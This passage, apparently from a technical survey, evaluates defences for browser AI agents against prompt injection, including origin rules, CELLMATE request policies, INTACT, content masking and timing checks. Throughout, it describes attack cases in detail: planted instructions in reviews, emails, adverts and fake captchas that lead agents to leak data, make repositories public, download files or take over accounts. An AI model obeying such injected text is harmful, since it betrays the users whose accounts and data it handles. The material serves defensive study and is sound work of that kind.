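Another approach is to detect the hostile pages, but none of the five detectors tested combined few misses with few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the pages with injections but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the pages with injections. These error rates are a good reason to check where data goes, which is possible even when nobody has noticed the attack.

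### Tasks that need several sites

People often use an agent because a job involves more than one site. Zverev and colleagues wrote 56 tasks for a test environment of 28 linked websites, and 22 of them required data to cross from one origin to another. That proportion depends on which tasks they chose, but the tasks are everyday ones, such as collecting laptop specifications from several retailers and putting them in a note-taking app.

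Trail of Bits' rule would block that job. SOPGuard would allow it but could interrupt each time the agent added a retailer's details to the notes. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people overlook warnings and that frequent requests for permission make them less careful.

Remembering the user's answer for each pair of origins would reduce the number of requests, but an injection could then exploit any pair the user had approved. Once a user has permanently allowed transfers from email to a shop, SOPGuard would not ask for approval when the agent copies the wrong email.

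Chrome's design has a similar difficulty. Suppose the user asks the agent to find a delivery address in an email and order a shed. The task requires the agent to read the email site and type into the shop's site. A hostile product description could contain instructions to copy the user's latest bank statement from the inbox into the box for delivery notes, and the origin sets would permit every step. The Critic would have to detect from the metadata that the text was wrong for that box.

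An origin limit is still useful here because it would keep the agent out of the user's bank account and work systems when the task doesn't need them. It gives much less protection to the sites that the task does need.

### Different authors under one origin

Origin rules also treat everything on a site as if it came from the same author. A frame has the origin of the site it came from, but a script runs with the origin of the page that loads it. When a shop loads an outside company's script to show reviews or advertisements, whatever the script writes becomes part of the shop's page. Chrome's design could hide a framed advertisement from the agent. If a script had written the same advertisement into the page, the browser would treat it as the shop's own text, and SOPGuard would give it the shop's label. Most pages contain third-party content, so this is common.

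Customer reviews and comments also have the site's origin. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports Google's guidance that even a trusted site's tools can return comments, reviews or forum posts containing hostile instructions. A rule that treats everything from a shop's origin as trusted therefore also covers text from anyone who can post a review there.

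An attack can also do all its damage within one site. A single origin may have both private and public areas, and an agent that copies account details into a public comment on the same site crosses no boundary that SOPGuard checks. Some attacks don't copy anything. In tests that SC Media reported, Zenity made Atlas change a user's private GitHub repositories to public ones, so anyone could read the code even though it stayed on GitHub.

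Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard against 56 attacks, including some within one origin. They assumed that once the model had read untrusted content, the attacker could choose its output. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded. No real attacker has that much control, so this is not an estimate of everyday risk, and the researchers were comparing SOPGuard with their own system. But the result shows how many of these attacks can get past an origin rule if the model doesn't resist them.

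They conclude that restoring the same-origin policy is the wrong approach for agents, because it interrupts legitimate transfers and permits harmful ones. The strength of the first objection depends on how often a user's work crosses sites. The second is hard to dispute, since the policy cannot distinguish a shop's "Buy" button from the review beside it when both have the same origin. Zverev and colleagues argue that only the site's operator can supply the information needed to distinguish them, element by element.

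## Limiting page elements and network requests

An origin limit controls which sites an agent may use, but not which buttons it may press there. An agent with permission to order a shed from a shop could also change the saved delivery address or cancel an earlier order. A finer rule would allow the new order and block the other two actions. Writing that rule requires defining "change the delivery address" in a way that software can check, and clicks and keystrokes are poorly suited to this.

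### Why rules about clicks fail

A rule that lets an agent click only at the coordinates (246, 1023), an example from Meng and colleagues, is meaningless because what lies at that point depends on the site, the state of the page and the screen resolution. Rules about numbered elements have much the same problem, since element 39 can be a search box on one page and a delete button on another.

Blocking a command for one destination doesn't work well either. In an attack on Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, the user asked the agent to investigate an issue (a problem report) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue's text told the agent to collect the user's private email address from their account on the discussion site Hacker News and send it to the attacker. When Meng and colleagues tried forbidding the agent Browser Use from navigating to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo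 and clicked the result. The rule covered only the "navigate" command, and there are too many other routes to a page to list in advance.

A page can also change after the harness captures it and before the agent clicks, so a check on the captured page may approve a harmless button while the click lands on a different one.

### Checking requests instead

However the agent carries it out, an action that changes something in the user's account normally makes the browser send an HTTP request to the site. A request has a method (usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit it), an address and sometimes a body of data. Its meaning is fairly stable, unlike that of a click. On the code-hosting site GitLab, a POST request to the address for SSH keys adds a key that can give its holder access to the user's code, whichever button triggered the request.

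Meng and colleagues built CELLMATE, a Chrome extension that intercepts each HTTP request from the agent's browser session and allows or blocks it. It requires no changes to the agent.

The extension interprets requests using an agent sitemap, a file that matches request patterns to named actions such as "ViewCart" or "PlaceOrder". Meng and colleagues expect each site's developers to write this file and publish it on the site. They wrote one for GitLab themselves, covering 51 project functions, by going through the list GitLab's software uses to map addresses to functions.

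The site's developers, or a trusted third party such as an employer, also write policies that allow certain actions, deny them, or allow them under a condition.

CELLMATE chooses among these policies before the agent starts. A language model reads the user's task and lists the sites the task names. For each site, the model then receives the task and the available policies and returns the smallest set the task needs. Neither step includes any web content, so an injected instruction can't influence the choice. The user reviews the result in a dialog, and the permissions then stay fixed until the user changes them. A task that names no site, such as "purchase a coffee maker", gets no permissions.

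### An Amazon checkout capped at 50 dollars

Suppose the user asks the agent to view their Amazon cart and place the order if the total is under $50. The model selects one policy that allows viewing the cart and another that allows placing an order up to a maximum amount, which it sets to $50. After the user approves both, CELLMATE treats Amazon's requests as follows.

| Request | Action in the sitemap | Decision |
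|---|---|---|
| GET to the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST to the cart page | UpdateCart | Block, because neither selected policy covers it |
| POST to the order address | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is at most 50 dollars |

The last decision takes the most work because the total appears on the checkout page, not in the order request. The sitemap entry gives the total's location, which in the researchers' example is the fourth line of the order summary. A content script watches that line and sends the figure to the extension's background script. The background script saves it because the checkout page is gone by the time the browser sends the order. CELLMATE allows the order if the saved total is 46 dollars but blocks it if the total is 54, even if an injection has completely taken over the agent.

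A hijacked agent could still place two orders of 49 dollars each. CELLMATE can count requests, so a policy can prevent this by allowing only one checkout. The agent might also raise the quantity of an item and order before the page recalculates the total. A small proxy program reduces this risk by slowing down rapid actions, but a complete fix needs help from the site. Amazon already disables the checkout button until the new total appears.

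The cap also depends on the page's layout. If Amazon added a line to the order summary, the sitemap could point to the wrong figure until someone corrected it. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers give such figures a permanent label. A hostile script that could rewrite the displayed total might also defeat the cap, although an attacker who can only post a product review could not rewrite the total.

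### What the CELLMATE tests cover

The researchers tested policy selection on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and code-hosting sites, using Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each model chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of the tasks in every category. The models did worse when a policy also needed details such as a spending limit. Of 32 such shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the policies and the details right on 26, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 31. A common mistake was leaving out a quantity.

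These models are about a year old, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. But the researchers rewrote many of the tasks to name the site naturally and include realistic limits, so the figures apply to clear requests. Some errors left out a permission the task needed, which is only inconvenient. Others granted too much access, and the user would have to notice this in the dialog.

Meng and colleagues tested security with WASP, a public benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents. Its attacks were too weak to be much of a test, succeeding less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models the researchers tried. So the researchers wrote scripts that carried out the attackers' 12 goals on GitLab directly, as if an injection had already taken full control. The goals included deleting a project and registering the attacker's SSH key. CELLMATE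 blocked all 12 attacks in tests where the user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it.

This is good evidence that the enforcement works when an attack needs an action outside the policy. The results don't cover attacks that use permitted actions, because the researchers left out the part of WASP that would have tested them. In WASP's Reddit attacks, the agent posts a phishing message or harassment as a comment. Commenting is permitted, and only the content is harmful.

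CELLMATE does not track where data comes from or what influenced a request. If the user allows comments on GitLab, a misled agent can put a private detail in a comment. In the Amazon example, if the policy allowed the agent to add items to the cart, a planted review could steer it to the wrong item, which costs $49.

The sitemap also has to list every action that matters for security. Meng and colleagues say that where it is incomplete or wrong, the user has only the protection they would have without CELLMATE. CELLMATE blocks unrelated sites by default, so this gap mainly affects the sites the task needs. CELLMATE doesn't inspect WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates, because their messages often have private formats.

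### Recording who wrote each element

Request rules limit the damage after text on a page has misled an agent. INTACT, which Iqbal published in October 2026, tries to limit what the text can influence in the first place. It collects its own information about the page in four steps, beginning with who wrote each element, so it needs no file from the site.

To separate the site's own content from what outside scripts add, INTACT runs its own script before any of the page's scripts. This script wraps the functions that create, insert and change elements. When another script calls one of them, INTACT uses the chain of calls to identify and record the responsible script. If a script generates more code, INTACT traces the new code back to that script. It treats any change it can't trace as untrusted.

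The second step labels each element with the actions it supports. INTACT has 76 rules for this, based mainly on the element's type and attributes, and 14 more that adjust the result for the element's surroundings. Clicking a paragraph of plain text does nothing, for example, unless the text is inside a link. A disabled button supports no actions. Some sites define their own elements, whose behaviour depends on a script. INTACT lets the agent use these only if the page declares each one's role, such as "button".

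The labels also include the effects of actions. Typing in a field on the shop's own page may change only that page, but typing in a field inside another company's frame sends information to that company, which can read the field.

### Showing the model one element at a time

In the third step, INTACT gives the model one page element at a time and prompts it to decide whether the task needs that element. An ordinary agent receives the whole page at once, so a sentence in an advertisement can affect what the model does with a button elsewhere. With INTACT, the model can respond with a click, text to type, a menu choice or no action. INTACT's code applies the response to the element just shown, so the model cannot select a different one.

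INTACT also gives the model a short log of the actions chosen so far to show how far the task has progressed. For example, the log might record that the agent typed something in the same form one element earlier. It contains no text from other elements. If the user asked to search for paper towels and the log shows that the agent has typed something, the model can infer that a "Search" button is probably next.

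A large page can have thousands of elements, so INTACT first divides the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters. The model picks the chunk that best suits the task, and INTACT then goes through it element by element. An attacker's text can influence which chunk the model picks, which might make the task fail, but the text can't determine the action on another element.

In the fourth step, the harness checks each action before performing it. It rejects any action that the element's labels don't allow, such as a click on a plain heading. It also pauses for the user's approval before acting on anything that another company created or changed.

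### An advertisement beside a checkout button

Suppose the user has a shed in their basket and asks the agent to check out. The shop's page has a "Check out" button and, above it, an "Add ten-year warranty" button. An advertising company's script has added an advertisement to the same page. The advertisement has a "Buy now" button that leads to the advertiser's site, and a plain sentence telling AI assistants to add the warranty and then press "Buy now". Iqbal found a real advertisement button of this kind, which the browser attributed to the site but INTACT attributed to the advertiser.

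An agent that reads the whole page sees the sentence and all three buttons. If the sentence influences the agent, it may add the warranty and then open the advertiser's site.

With INTACT, the model receives the sentence only when choosing an action for that sentence. Even if the sentence leads the model to answer "click", the harness rejects the click because plain text has nothing to activate. When the model reaches the warranty button, it receives the user's request and the button's label, and neither gives it a reason to add a warranty.

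The "Buy now" button is harder for the model to judge because, on its own, it looks like a reasonable way to check out. If the model tries to click it, the harness pauses for approval, since the button came from the advertising company. The shop's own "Check out" button needs no approval.

INTACT treats an element as untrusted if another company's script has changed it, including by attaching code that runs when someone clicks. If the shop uses outside software to measure clicks, that software could therefore make the genuine checkout button require approval too.

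INTACT also assumes the shop is honest and trusts whatever its server and scripts deliver. A customer review usually arrives this way, so INTACT would treat it as the shop's text. Reading one element at a time still stops the review from affecting decisions about other buttons. But if the shop lets reviewers post links, the agent could follow a hostile one without asking. Iqbal acknowledges a similar gap for content that a site's own script fetches from another company, and suggests tracking such data as a future addition.

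### How much INTACT found and stopped

Iqbal tested the recording step on the home pages of 1,270 popular websites. The browser attributed an average of 10% of a page's elements to third parties, while INTACT attributed 22.7%. Across all the pages, the browser wrongly attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself.

The browser missed many interactive third-party elements, including 90.3% of those a user can type in and 92.2% of those that can submit a form. This suggests that Chrome's approach of hiding unrelated frames leaves much third-party content visible.

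The 58.7% figure relies on a broad definition of third-party content, which includes the site's own elements if another company's script changed them. INTACT also identifies companies by domain name, so it counts samsclubimages.com as a different party from Sam's Club. The true share of content from outsiders is probably somewhat lower, but the gap is too large for these cases to explain fully.

For the attack test, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 of these pages. About half were notes with instructions to click something elsewhere on the page, and the rest were input fields with instructions to copy in data from the page. The test model, gpt-6-luna, was told to act like a compromised agent and follow injected instructions. Iqbal compared INTACT with an ordinary planner that used the same model but read the whole page at once.

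| Result | Whole-page planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got an action into the plan | 797 of 1,091 (73.1%) | 140 of 1,091 (12.8%) |
| Attacks that got all the requested data copied | 345 of 546 | 0 of 546 |
| What happens to the attacker's action | The agent performs it | The harness rejects it or asks the user |

INTACT's 12.8% is therefore not a rate of successful attacks. Only eight of the 140 cases came from notes, and in each the model tried to click the note itself. The other 132 came from the attacker's input fields. Usually the model tried to press a "Continue" button that was beside the field and looked like the next step in a form. An attack of this kind would still need the user's approval.

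Approval requests should be fairly rare in normal use. Without an attack, INTACT would have interrupted 112 of the 1,091 tasks, and in 58 of those the agent was answering a cookie or consent notice. A user who often approves such requests might also approve a click on the attacker's button.

In one of Iqbal's examples, a card company's frame in a payment form contains a hidden field with a request for the names of the items in the cart. The whole-page planner copied the names into the field. INTACT's model couldn't do this because it never saw the names while it was deciding about the field.

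### What the model loses

An agent that sees one element at a time sometimes misses information it needs. Iqbal reports that this disrupted 40 of 1,091 tasks (3.7%). In these tasks, an AI judge rated the whole-page plan suitable and INTACT's plan unsuitable.

The judge model could not assess about a third of the plans, mostly because the answer depended on a later page. The 40 tasks make up 6.5% of the 611 for which it assessed both plans. The same model wrote and judged the plans, and nobody ran them to see whether they worked. The true figure could therefore be higher than 3.7%.

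INTACT can't compare values in different elements, so it can't handle ordinary requests such as putting the cheaper of two sheds in the basket. Its many separate calls to the model also make planning much slower.

### Hiding what outsiders wrote

Other designs let the model plan from the whole page except the parts that outsiders wrote, which they hide or restrict. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace each review, comment or advertisement with a labelled placeholder. If the agent needs something from the hidden text, it sends a question to a second model, which can read the text but can't act. The answer has to be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a short list, so it can't pass on a review's instruction to visit a website.

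The researchers strengthened WASP's GitLab attacks and ran them against Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the model's instructions and never with masking. When the researchers wrongly marked one element as trusted, the success rate with masking rose to 6%. With only 12 attacker goals, the difference between 6% and 8% means little, but masking clearly can't guarantee protection if even one element is mislabelled.

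Masking barely affected the agents' success on ten purpose-built websites, and it raised the typical cost of a task by at most 84%. Some GitLab tasks needed free text, such as a contributor's name, and the agent could complete these only if the user approved the text first.

An attacker can still make the second model give a wrong answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it asks the second model a yes-or-no question about each one. If the second model wrongly answers "yes" for the attacker's project, the agent invites the colleague to that project. Zverev and colleagues found that 4.6% to 6.8% of their attacks succeeded despite masking when the attacker could choose the second model's answers. Zverev was a lead author of both papers, so this is not an independent test.

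*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli et al., 2026) works without labels from the site. A model decides whether the task needs each button, link or field, using only the user's task and the chain of page elements that contains the item. A second check works down the same chain and looks for signs of outside content, such as a "Reviews" heading, before it reads that content. Ordinary code then removes the items the task doesn't need and makes any remaining outside content read-only.

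This relies on outside text rarely appearing in those chains. Villa and colleagues examined about 90,000 pieces of outside content from real pages and found that only 1.2% contained something an agent could click or fill in. In nearly all of those, a warning sign came first.

In tests with three kinds of hostile pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent's success rate on normal tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%, so it completed about one-ninth fewer tasks. The tests covered a fairly narrow kind of attack, in which pop-ups try to get the agent to click on them. Prismata doesn't cover images, or false reviews that sway a purchase when the task requires reading reviews.

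Iqbal objects that a site's owner can't label everything, because outside scripts add content the owner may not know about. Labels from a model depend on that model's judgement. Both objections are fair, but masking and Prismata may protect the user better than INTACT on an online shop with many reviews and few outside scripts, because they treat customer reviews as untrusted and INTACT generally doesn't.

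### Who has to cooperate

The four designs depend on different people and assumptions.

| Design | Source of its information | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE | The site's owner publishes a sitemap, and the owner or a trusted third party writes policies | The browser is uncompromised, and no other extension interferes with its requests |
| INTACT | INTACT's script records it as the page loads | The page's scripts don't tamper with that script, and the site is honest |
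| Untrusted Content Masking | The site's owner or a model labels the page | The labels are correct, and the site is honest |
| Prismata | A model infers it from the page's structure | The structure gives enough clues, and the site blocks hostile scripts |

The largest practical obstacle for CELLMATE is that it needs site owners to cooperate. Meng and colleagues argue that site owners want to protect their users and already maintain similar files. Iqbal points out that sites have been slow to adopt even established protections such as Content Security Policy. An employer could write sitemaps for the few systems its staff use most, which seems more realistic than waiting for every site to provide one.

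*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that sites publish a file of rules for agents. The file helps only if software can enforce it. Automation software can apply the rules about parts of a page directly, but other instructions are in ordinary language and depend on the agent's model to follow them.

*AC4A* (2026) maps page elements to permissions in a configuration file. In its example, an agent with permission to read a game's history sees the history, while solid boxes cover the delete buttons. The approach is easy to understand, but someone has to update the file when the page changes.

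Labels from site owners could also fill the gap in CELLMATE's tracking. In Zverev and colleagues' system, SPIDES, a shop marks its reviews as untrusted and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES initially hides both from the model. If the model requests the card number, SPIDES requires the user's approval before the agent sends anything to another site. If the model reads a review, SPIDES requires approval for further clicks on a trusted site, because the review might have prompted them.

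None of the 56 test attacks succeeded against SPIDES, and the agent completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the normal tasks, depending on the model. All the test sites were labeled correctly. SPIDES treats unmarked content on a trusted site as trustworthy and public, so if a real shop forgot to mark its reviews, SPIDES would trust them.

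## Automatic clicks, form entries and downloads

After a rule allows an agent to use a button or field, the browser carries out the action under its own older rules. Many of these rules treat a click as evidence that a person is present and wants something to happen.

### What one click unlocks

A page's scripts can open a pop-up window only after a recent user gesture. According to MDN's *Transient activation*, a reference page for web developers, key presses and the end of a touch count, but moving the mouse and turning its wheel do not. The gesture expires after a timeout, and some functions, such as opening a window, can use it up sooner.

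A single gesture can do more than allow pop-ups. According to the blog text/plain (2020), it can also let a page write to the clipboard or ask the user for a file to upload, and it can change how the browser handles downloads. A gesture can also let the page's scripts read a password that the password manager has filled in.

When an agent clicks a button such as "More photos" on a hostile page, the page can also replace the contents of the user's clipboard if the browser treats the click as a user gesture. The next time the user pastes a web address, it could be the attacker's. Fortune (2025) reported that a user had demonstrated clipboard injection on Atlas soon after its launch, with copy commands hidden in buttons. In a remote browser, the page writes to the server's clipboard, and the text reaches the user's laptop only if the service links the two clipboards.

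### Two ways for software to click

Whether an agent's click counts as a user gesture depends on how the harness produces it. If a script calls an element's click function, the element responds, but the browser sets the event's isTrusted flag to false. *HTMLElement#click*, part of the Web Platform Tests suite that browser makers share, clicks an element by script and fails if the browser marks the event as trusted. A scripted click doesn't normally unlock features that require a user gesture.

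A harness can instead send a mouse command through the DevTools Protocol. The browser handles the command much like a press of a real mouse button, and the page receives an event with isTrusted set to true. Ivan Castellanos recommended this method in Srol's Stack Overflow thread on how an extension could imitate a user's clicks.

The flag is therefore useful for detecting ordinary script-made clicks, such as the one that could start the Gmail task in Claude for Chrome, but it can't distinguish a person from an agent that uses the protocol.

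Remote isolation may make script-made clicks even harder to distinguish from real ones. For the page to work properly, the remote browser has to reproduce each forwarded click as real input. If the client program on the laptop doesn't first check whether a click is flagged as trusted, a script-made click on the local copy could become a trusted click on the real page.

### Telling agents from people

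An agent in the user's own browser shares the user's network address and cookies, and its browser usually looks like any other copy of Chrome. Agents can identify themselves by signing their requests through a scheme called Web Bot Auth, but nothing forces them to.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) measured other signs that a visitor is an agent. They built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and recorded how visitors used it. Seven agents, including Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Browser Use, made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did the same tasks.

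The visitors were hard to tell apart by the technical details of their browsers, because several agents shared the same ones. Their behaviour distinguished them much better. Some agents pasted whole answers into fields, some repeatedly deleted and retyped text, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on these signals detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one.

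The study used one website and a small group of students, and the researchers accept that later agents may behave more like people. A developer could fairly easily add mouse movements and typing delays to an agent. The classifier also does not distinguish hijacked agents from other agents, so a shop that blocked everything it flagged would also turn away honest customers' agents.

Eshed says that employers' external security tools can't distinguish an agent's logins and data uploads from a person's, but that LayerX's product can. The announcement doesn't explain how. The product might use typing and mouse behaviour, since an extension can observe both.

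The maker of an agentic browser can more easily distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, because its own software receives the agent's commands and can label them before they reach the page. This is even easier in a cloud browser, where all input comes from the harness except while a person has taken control. The labels identify who clicked, but they don't show whether the agent was following an attacker's instructions after a prompt injection.

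### When the page changes before the click

An agent may decide where to click from a capture of the page, then click several seconds later, after the page has changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, an advertisement may slide over a button in that time. A person who sees this happen usually stops, but the agent may click the advertisement.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases. Nine were pages built to change on a schedule, and five were real websites, including the home pages of eBay and Amazon with their rotating promotions. The changes were of three kinds:

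| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
| A value | A ticket goes from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| A time limit | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use were the three agents that coped with layout changes. They select a particular element rather than a screen position, so the click reaches the intended link if it still exists and usually fails if it doesn't. This gives no protection when the price beside the correct button has changed.

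The Bitcoin case is one of the harsher ones, since most people would also fail if the price changed while they were preparing the answer. An expired code usually makes a task fail without harming anyone. The pop-up and the ticket matter more for security, because a hostile page could deliberately time either change without using a prompt injection.

In the proposed check, a script uses two standard browser functions to record changes to the DOM and to the size of visible elements while the model is thinking. Just before the click, the harness checks the record and, if it contains any changes, cancels the click and alerts the user. The researchers added the check to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed every case. In ten runs of each case, the agent made none of the earlier mistakes. Instructing the model to watch for page updates had made no measurable difference.

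About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the click, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. The researchers tried to time a page change to fall within that gap. They succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts with a fixed delay and three times in 1,000 with a random one.

The larger problem is false alarms, because many pages change constantly. A refreshed advertisement at the bottom of a page can cancel a click on a button at the top. The test counted mistakes, not completed tasks, so an agent that never opened the right eBay promotion would still have scored as protected. The check also misses changes inside frames that don't share the page's origin, and its function for detecting size changes doesn't report an element that moves without changing size.

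Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action with a condition attached, such as "press this button only if it is still in the same place". The browser would test the condition and press the button in one step, leaving no gap between the check and the click in which the page could change. Unrelated changes to the page would not stop the click. CELLMATE's spending cap already does something similar for prices.

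Any such check has to run where the real page runs, because the isolated copy that an agent views on a laptop is slightly out of date. A local check could approve a click on a button that the remote page has already replaced.

### Saved addresses and cards

In 2025 the security company Guardio used an AI tool to build a fake Walmart shop for its study *Scamlexity*, opened the shop in Perplexity's Comet browser, and typed "Buy me an Apple Watch". Comet found the watch, put it in the cart, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation.

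Comet sometimes refused because the site looked suspicious, and sometimes asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, doesn't give the number of runs, so the test shows that the failure was possible but not how common it was.

The page contained no hidden instructions. An origin limit would have allowed the shop because it was the site the user had opened, and running its code on a server would not have made the shop legitimate. A new cloud browser would have helped because it has no saved card. According to Futurism, OpenAI's help page stated that Atlas's agent could not use autofill data or saved passwords, which would also keep a saved card out of its reach.

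Autofill can also give away more than the agent intends. *LoginTrap* (2026), reviewing earlier research, notes that a browser may put sensitive values into fields that the page has hidden or covered. Iqbal points out that a hidden field is missing from the accessibility tree, yet the browser submits it with the rest of the form. An agent that reads the tree could fill in a name and an email address and press "Send" without learning that the browser also sent a home address.

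A page's script can read each character as the agent types it and pass it to a server immediately, before anyone presses "Send". In the University of Washington tests, the form that stole data from Atlas submitted itself. An approval request attached to the "Send" button would come too late in both cases. Either the user has to approve the text before the agent types it, or the browser has to hold the resulting request.

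*GapLeak* (2026) describes a less conspicuous way to collect information. A website's operator adds a form field for something the user never provided, such as a date of birth. The agent can leave the field blank and risk failing the task, or take the answer from a source it can reach but has no permission to use, such as the user's email. The form is legitimate and contains no injection, so a filter for hostile text would not detect the problem. An agent in a remote browser that is logged in only to that website can reach far fewer sources of personal information.

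### Passwords the model never sees

A password field displays dots, but the page still contains the real characters, which is how Claude for Chrome and Atlas could read them in the University of Washington tests. An agent that works only from screenshots sees the dots, but one that reads field values or runs scripts may get the password unless the harness removes it from the data it captures.

Parker explains that Chrome keeps stored passwords from the model. The agent asks the user, and Chrome itself then signs in to the site through Google Password Manager. This works because the agent can use the signed-in site without knowing the password. The harness still has to blank out the password field afterwards, or the next capture of the page could include the password.

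Password managers are also less likely than models to mistake an imitation site for the real one, because they compare a site's address with the one they saved. In another of Guardio's tests, Comet received an email that was supposedly from Wells Fargo but came from a new ProtonMail address. It opened the link, treated a real phishing page as the bank's and prompted the user to enter their login details. A password manager would normally not have offered to fill in the password on that page. But the user might have typed it anyway, since the agent had opened the page while handling the inbox.

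*LoginTrap* cites work showing that filling passwords automatically can expose them without any deliberate action by the user. Requiring a gesture before page scripts can read the password limits this risk, but an agent's click through the DevTools Protocol could satisfy the requirement, even if the click was unrelated to logging in.

### Where a download goes

Guardio also got Comet to download a file. In the test, a user receives a message, apparently from their doctor's office, with a link to blood test results, and asks the agent to deal with it. The linked page shows a captcha, a test to prove that a visitor is human. In invisible text, the attacker describes this captcha as a special one that an AI may solve by pressing a button. Comet pressed the button, and the browser saved a harmless file.

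A local browser saves a file like this to the user's disk. The file may do nothing until someone opens it, but a user expecting test results has reason to open it. An agent with tools outside the browser might open it without being asked. According to OpenAI's help page, the Atlas agent could not download files, run code in the browser or access the computer's file system, which would prevent this kind of attack.

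With an isolation service, the file first reaches the remote machine, where the employer can block it or let it through to the laptop. Two intermediate options are common. Remote viewing opens the document on the server and shows the user only its contents, so a malicious document attacks a disposable machine. File cleaning takes the document apart and gives the user a rebuilt copy without macros, scripts or other active parts. Cleaning is more convenient, but its safety depends on the cleaning software, which has to process the hostile original.

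A cloud browser saves downloaded files on the server, where they are normally deleted when the session ends unless the service stores them elsewhere. This removes unwanted downloads, but it can also delete a file the agent was asked to retrieve.

Suppose a supplier publishes its shed prices as a spreadsheet, and the user asks the agent to copy them into the company's stock list. If the agent gets only a remote view, it has to read the figures from an image, so it may misread some or miss a second sheet. A cleaned copy keeps the cells but may lose a macro that calculates the discounts. The original file works best, and the agent can open it fairly safely on a disposable machine.

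None of these options deals with a spreadsheet cell containing instructions for AI agents to change the supplier's bank details. The agent needs the spreadsheet's text, and removing all of it would also remove the prices. A narrower approach is to extract only what the task requires, such as product codes and numbers, and pass nothing else to the agent that can edit the stock list. This approach resembles the restricted answers in Untrusted Content Masking. Extraction fails when the task needs free text, such as the terms of a contract.

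If the user wants the original spreadsheet on their laptop, any malicious code in the file comes with it.

### Uploads

To upload a file, a person clicks to open a file picker and chooses the file. The DevTools Protocol has a command that attaches a file to an upload field without showing the picker. If a harness on a laptop gives the model unrestricted use of this command, the model can send any file the browser can read. Restricting the agent to files the user has attached to the task is much safer.

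A remote browser starts without the user's files, so a misled agent can upload only what someone has already sent to the server. Isolation services can also block all uploads to a site. Policy code in the page can inspect a file when it is added to an upload field. This is useful for enforcing a rule such as "no customer records", although encrypted archives are hard to inspect.

These controls monitor the upload field, but an attacker may be able to steal a file without using it. A browser can display a file from the user's disk like a web page, and an agent that opens the file can send its contents in an ordinary web request. Zenity's researchers used this method against Comet.

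### Zenity's attacks on five products

Zenity's Black Hat demonstrations covered Claude for Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The attackers planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and social media posts, and the user then made a routine request, such as for an inbox summary. In *PleaseFix*, Zenity's chief technology officer, Bargury (2026), describes the weaknesses as design choices rather than ordinary bugs.

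The table groups the results by what each attack relied on. Zenity did not test a remote browser that the agent controls directly, so the last column is deduced from the design of such a browser.

| Harm | What the attack needed | In a separate remote browser |
|---|---|---|
| Comet read the user's files and sent them out | Access to local files | Removed, because the agent finds only the server's files |
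| Comet and Gemini gave the attacker control of the computer; Copilot corrupted a database | Access to programs running on the user's computer | Removed, unless the server runs similar programs |
| Comet took over a 1Password account | An unlocked password manager in the same browser | Removed if that browser lacks the password manager |
| Copilot leaked the user's browsing history | The user's history | Removed if the browser starts with an empty history |
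| Claude copied emails, shared a Google Drive and took over Slack and X accounts | Logged-in sessions | Remains for accounts logged in there |
| Atlas sent phishing messages on WhatsApp and arranged an Amazon order | Logged-in sessions | Remains for accounts logged in there |
| Gemini deleted rented servers; Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository | Logged-in sessions and false entries in the browsing history | Remains if the browser keeps both |

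The Comet attack on local files began with a meeting invitation. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains that once the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent browsed the computer's folders, opened sensitive files and leaked what it read without further input.

Developers often run databases and other tools on their own computers and use them through a browser. These tools tend to trust anything that connects from the same machine. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Comet freely opened these tools' pages. Gemini and Edge tried to block them, but the researchers quickly got around the blocks. They then used Gemini to take control of the computer through a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code. SC Media reported that the researchers couldn't make Gemini interfere with local files, but code in a notebook can usually read the user's files.

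An isolation service designed for people may not stop these attacks. It sends web pages to a server, but an agent in the laptop's own browser can still open files and tools on the laptop, because they are not on the web. To prevent this, the agent's browser has to run on another machine. According to Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser*, OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Agent used a remotely hosted browser, and Atlas moved the agent into the user's own browser.

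The attack on Claude needed only access to the user's accounts. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how hidden text in an email got Claude to load a code package that looked harmless. The package ran inside Gmail's page with the user's login and sent the inbox to the attacker. To take over a Slack or X account, the attacker started a sign-in or password reset and had Claude read the verification code from Gmail. Emailed codes are therefore a weak second check when the agent can read the user's email.

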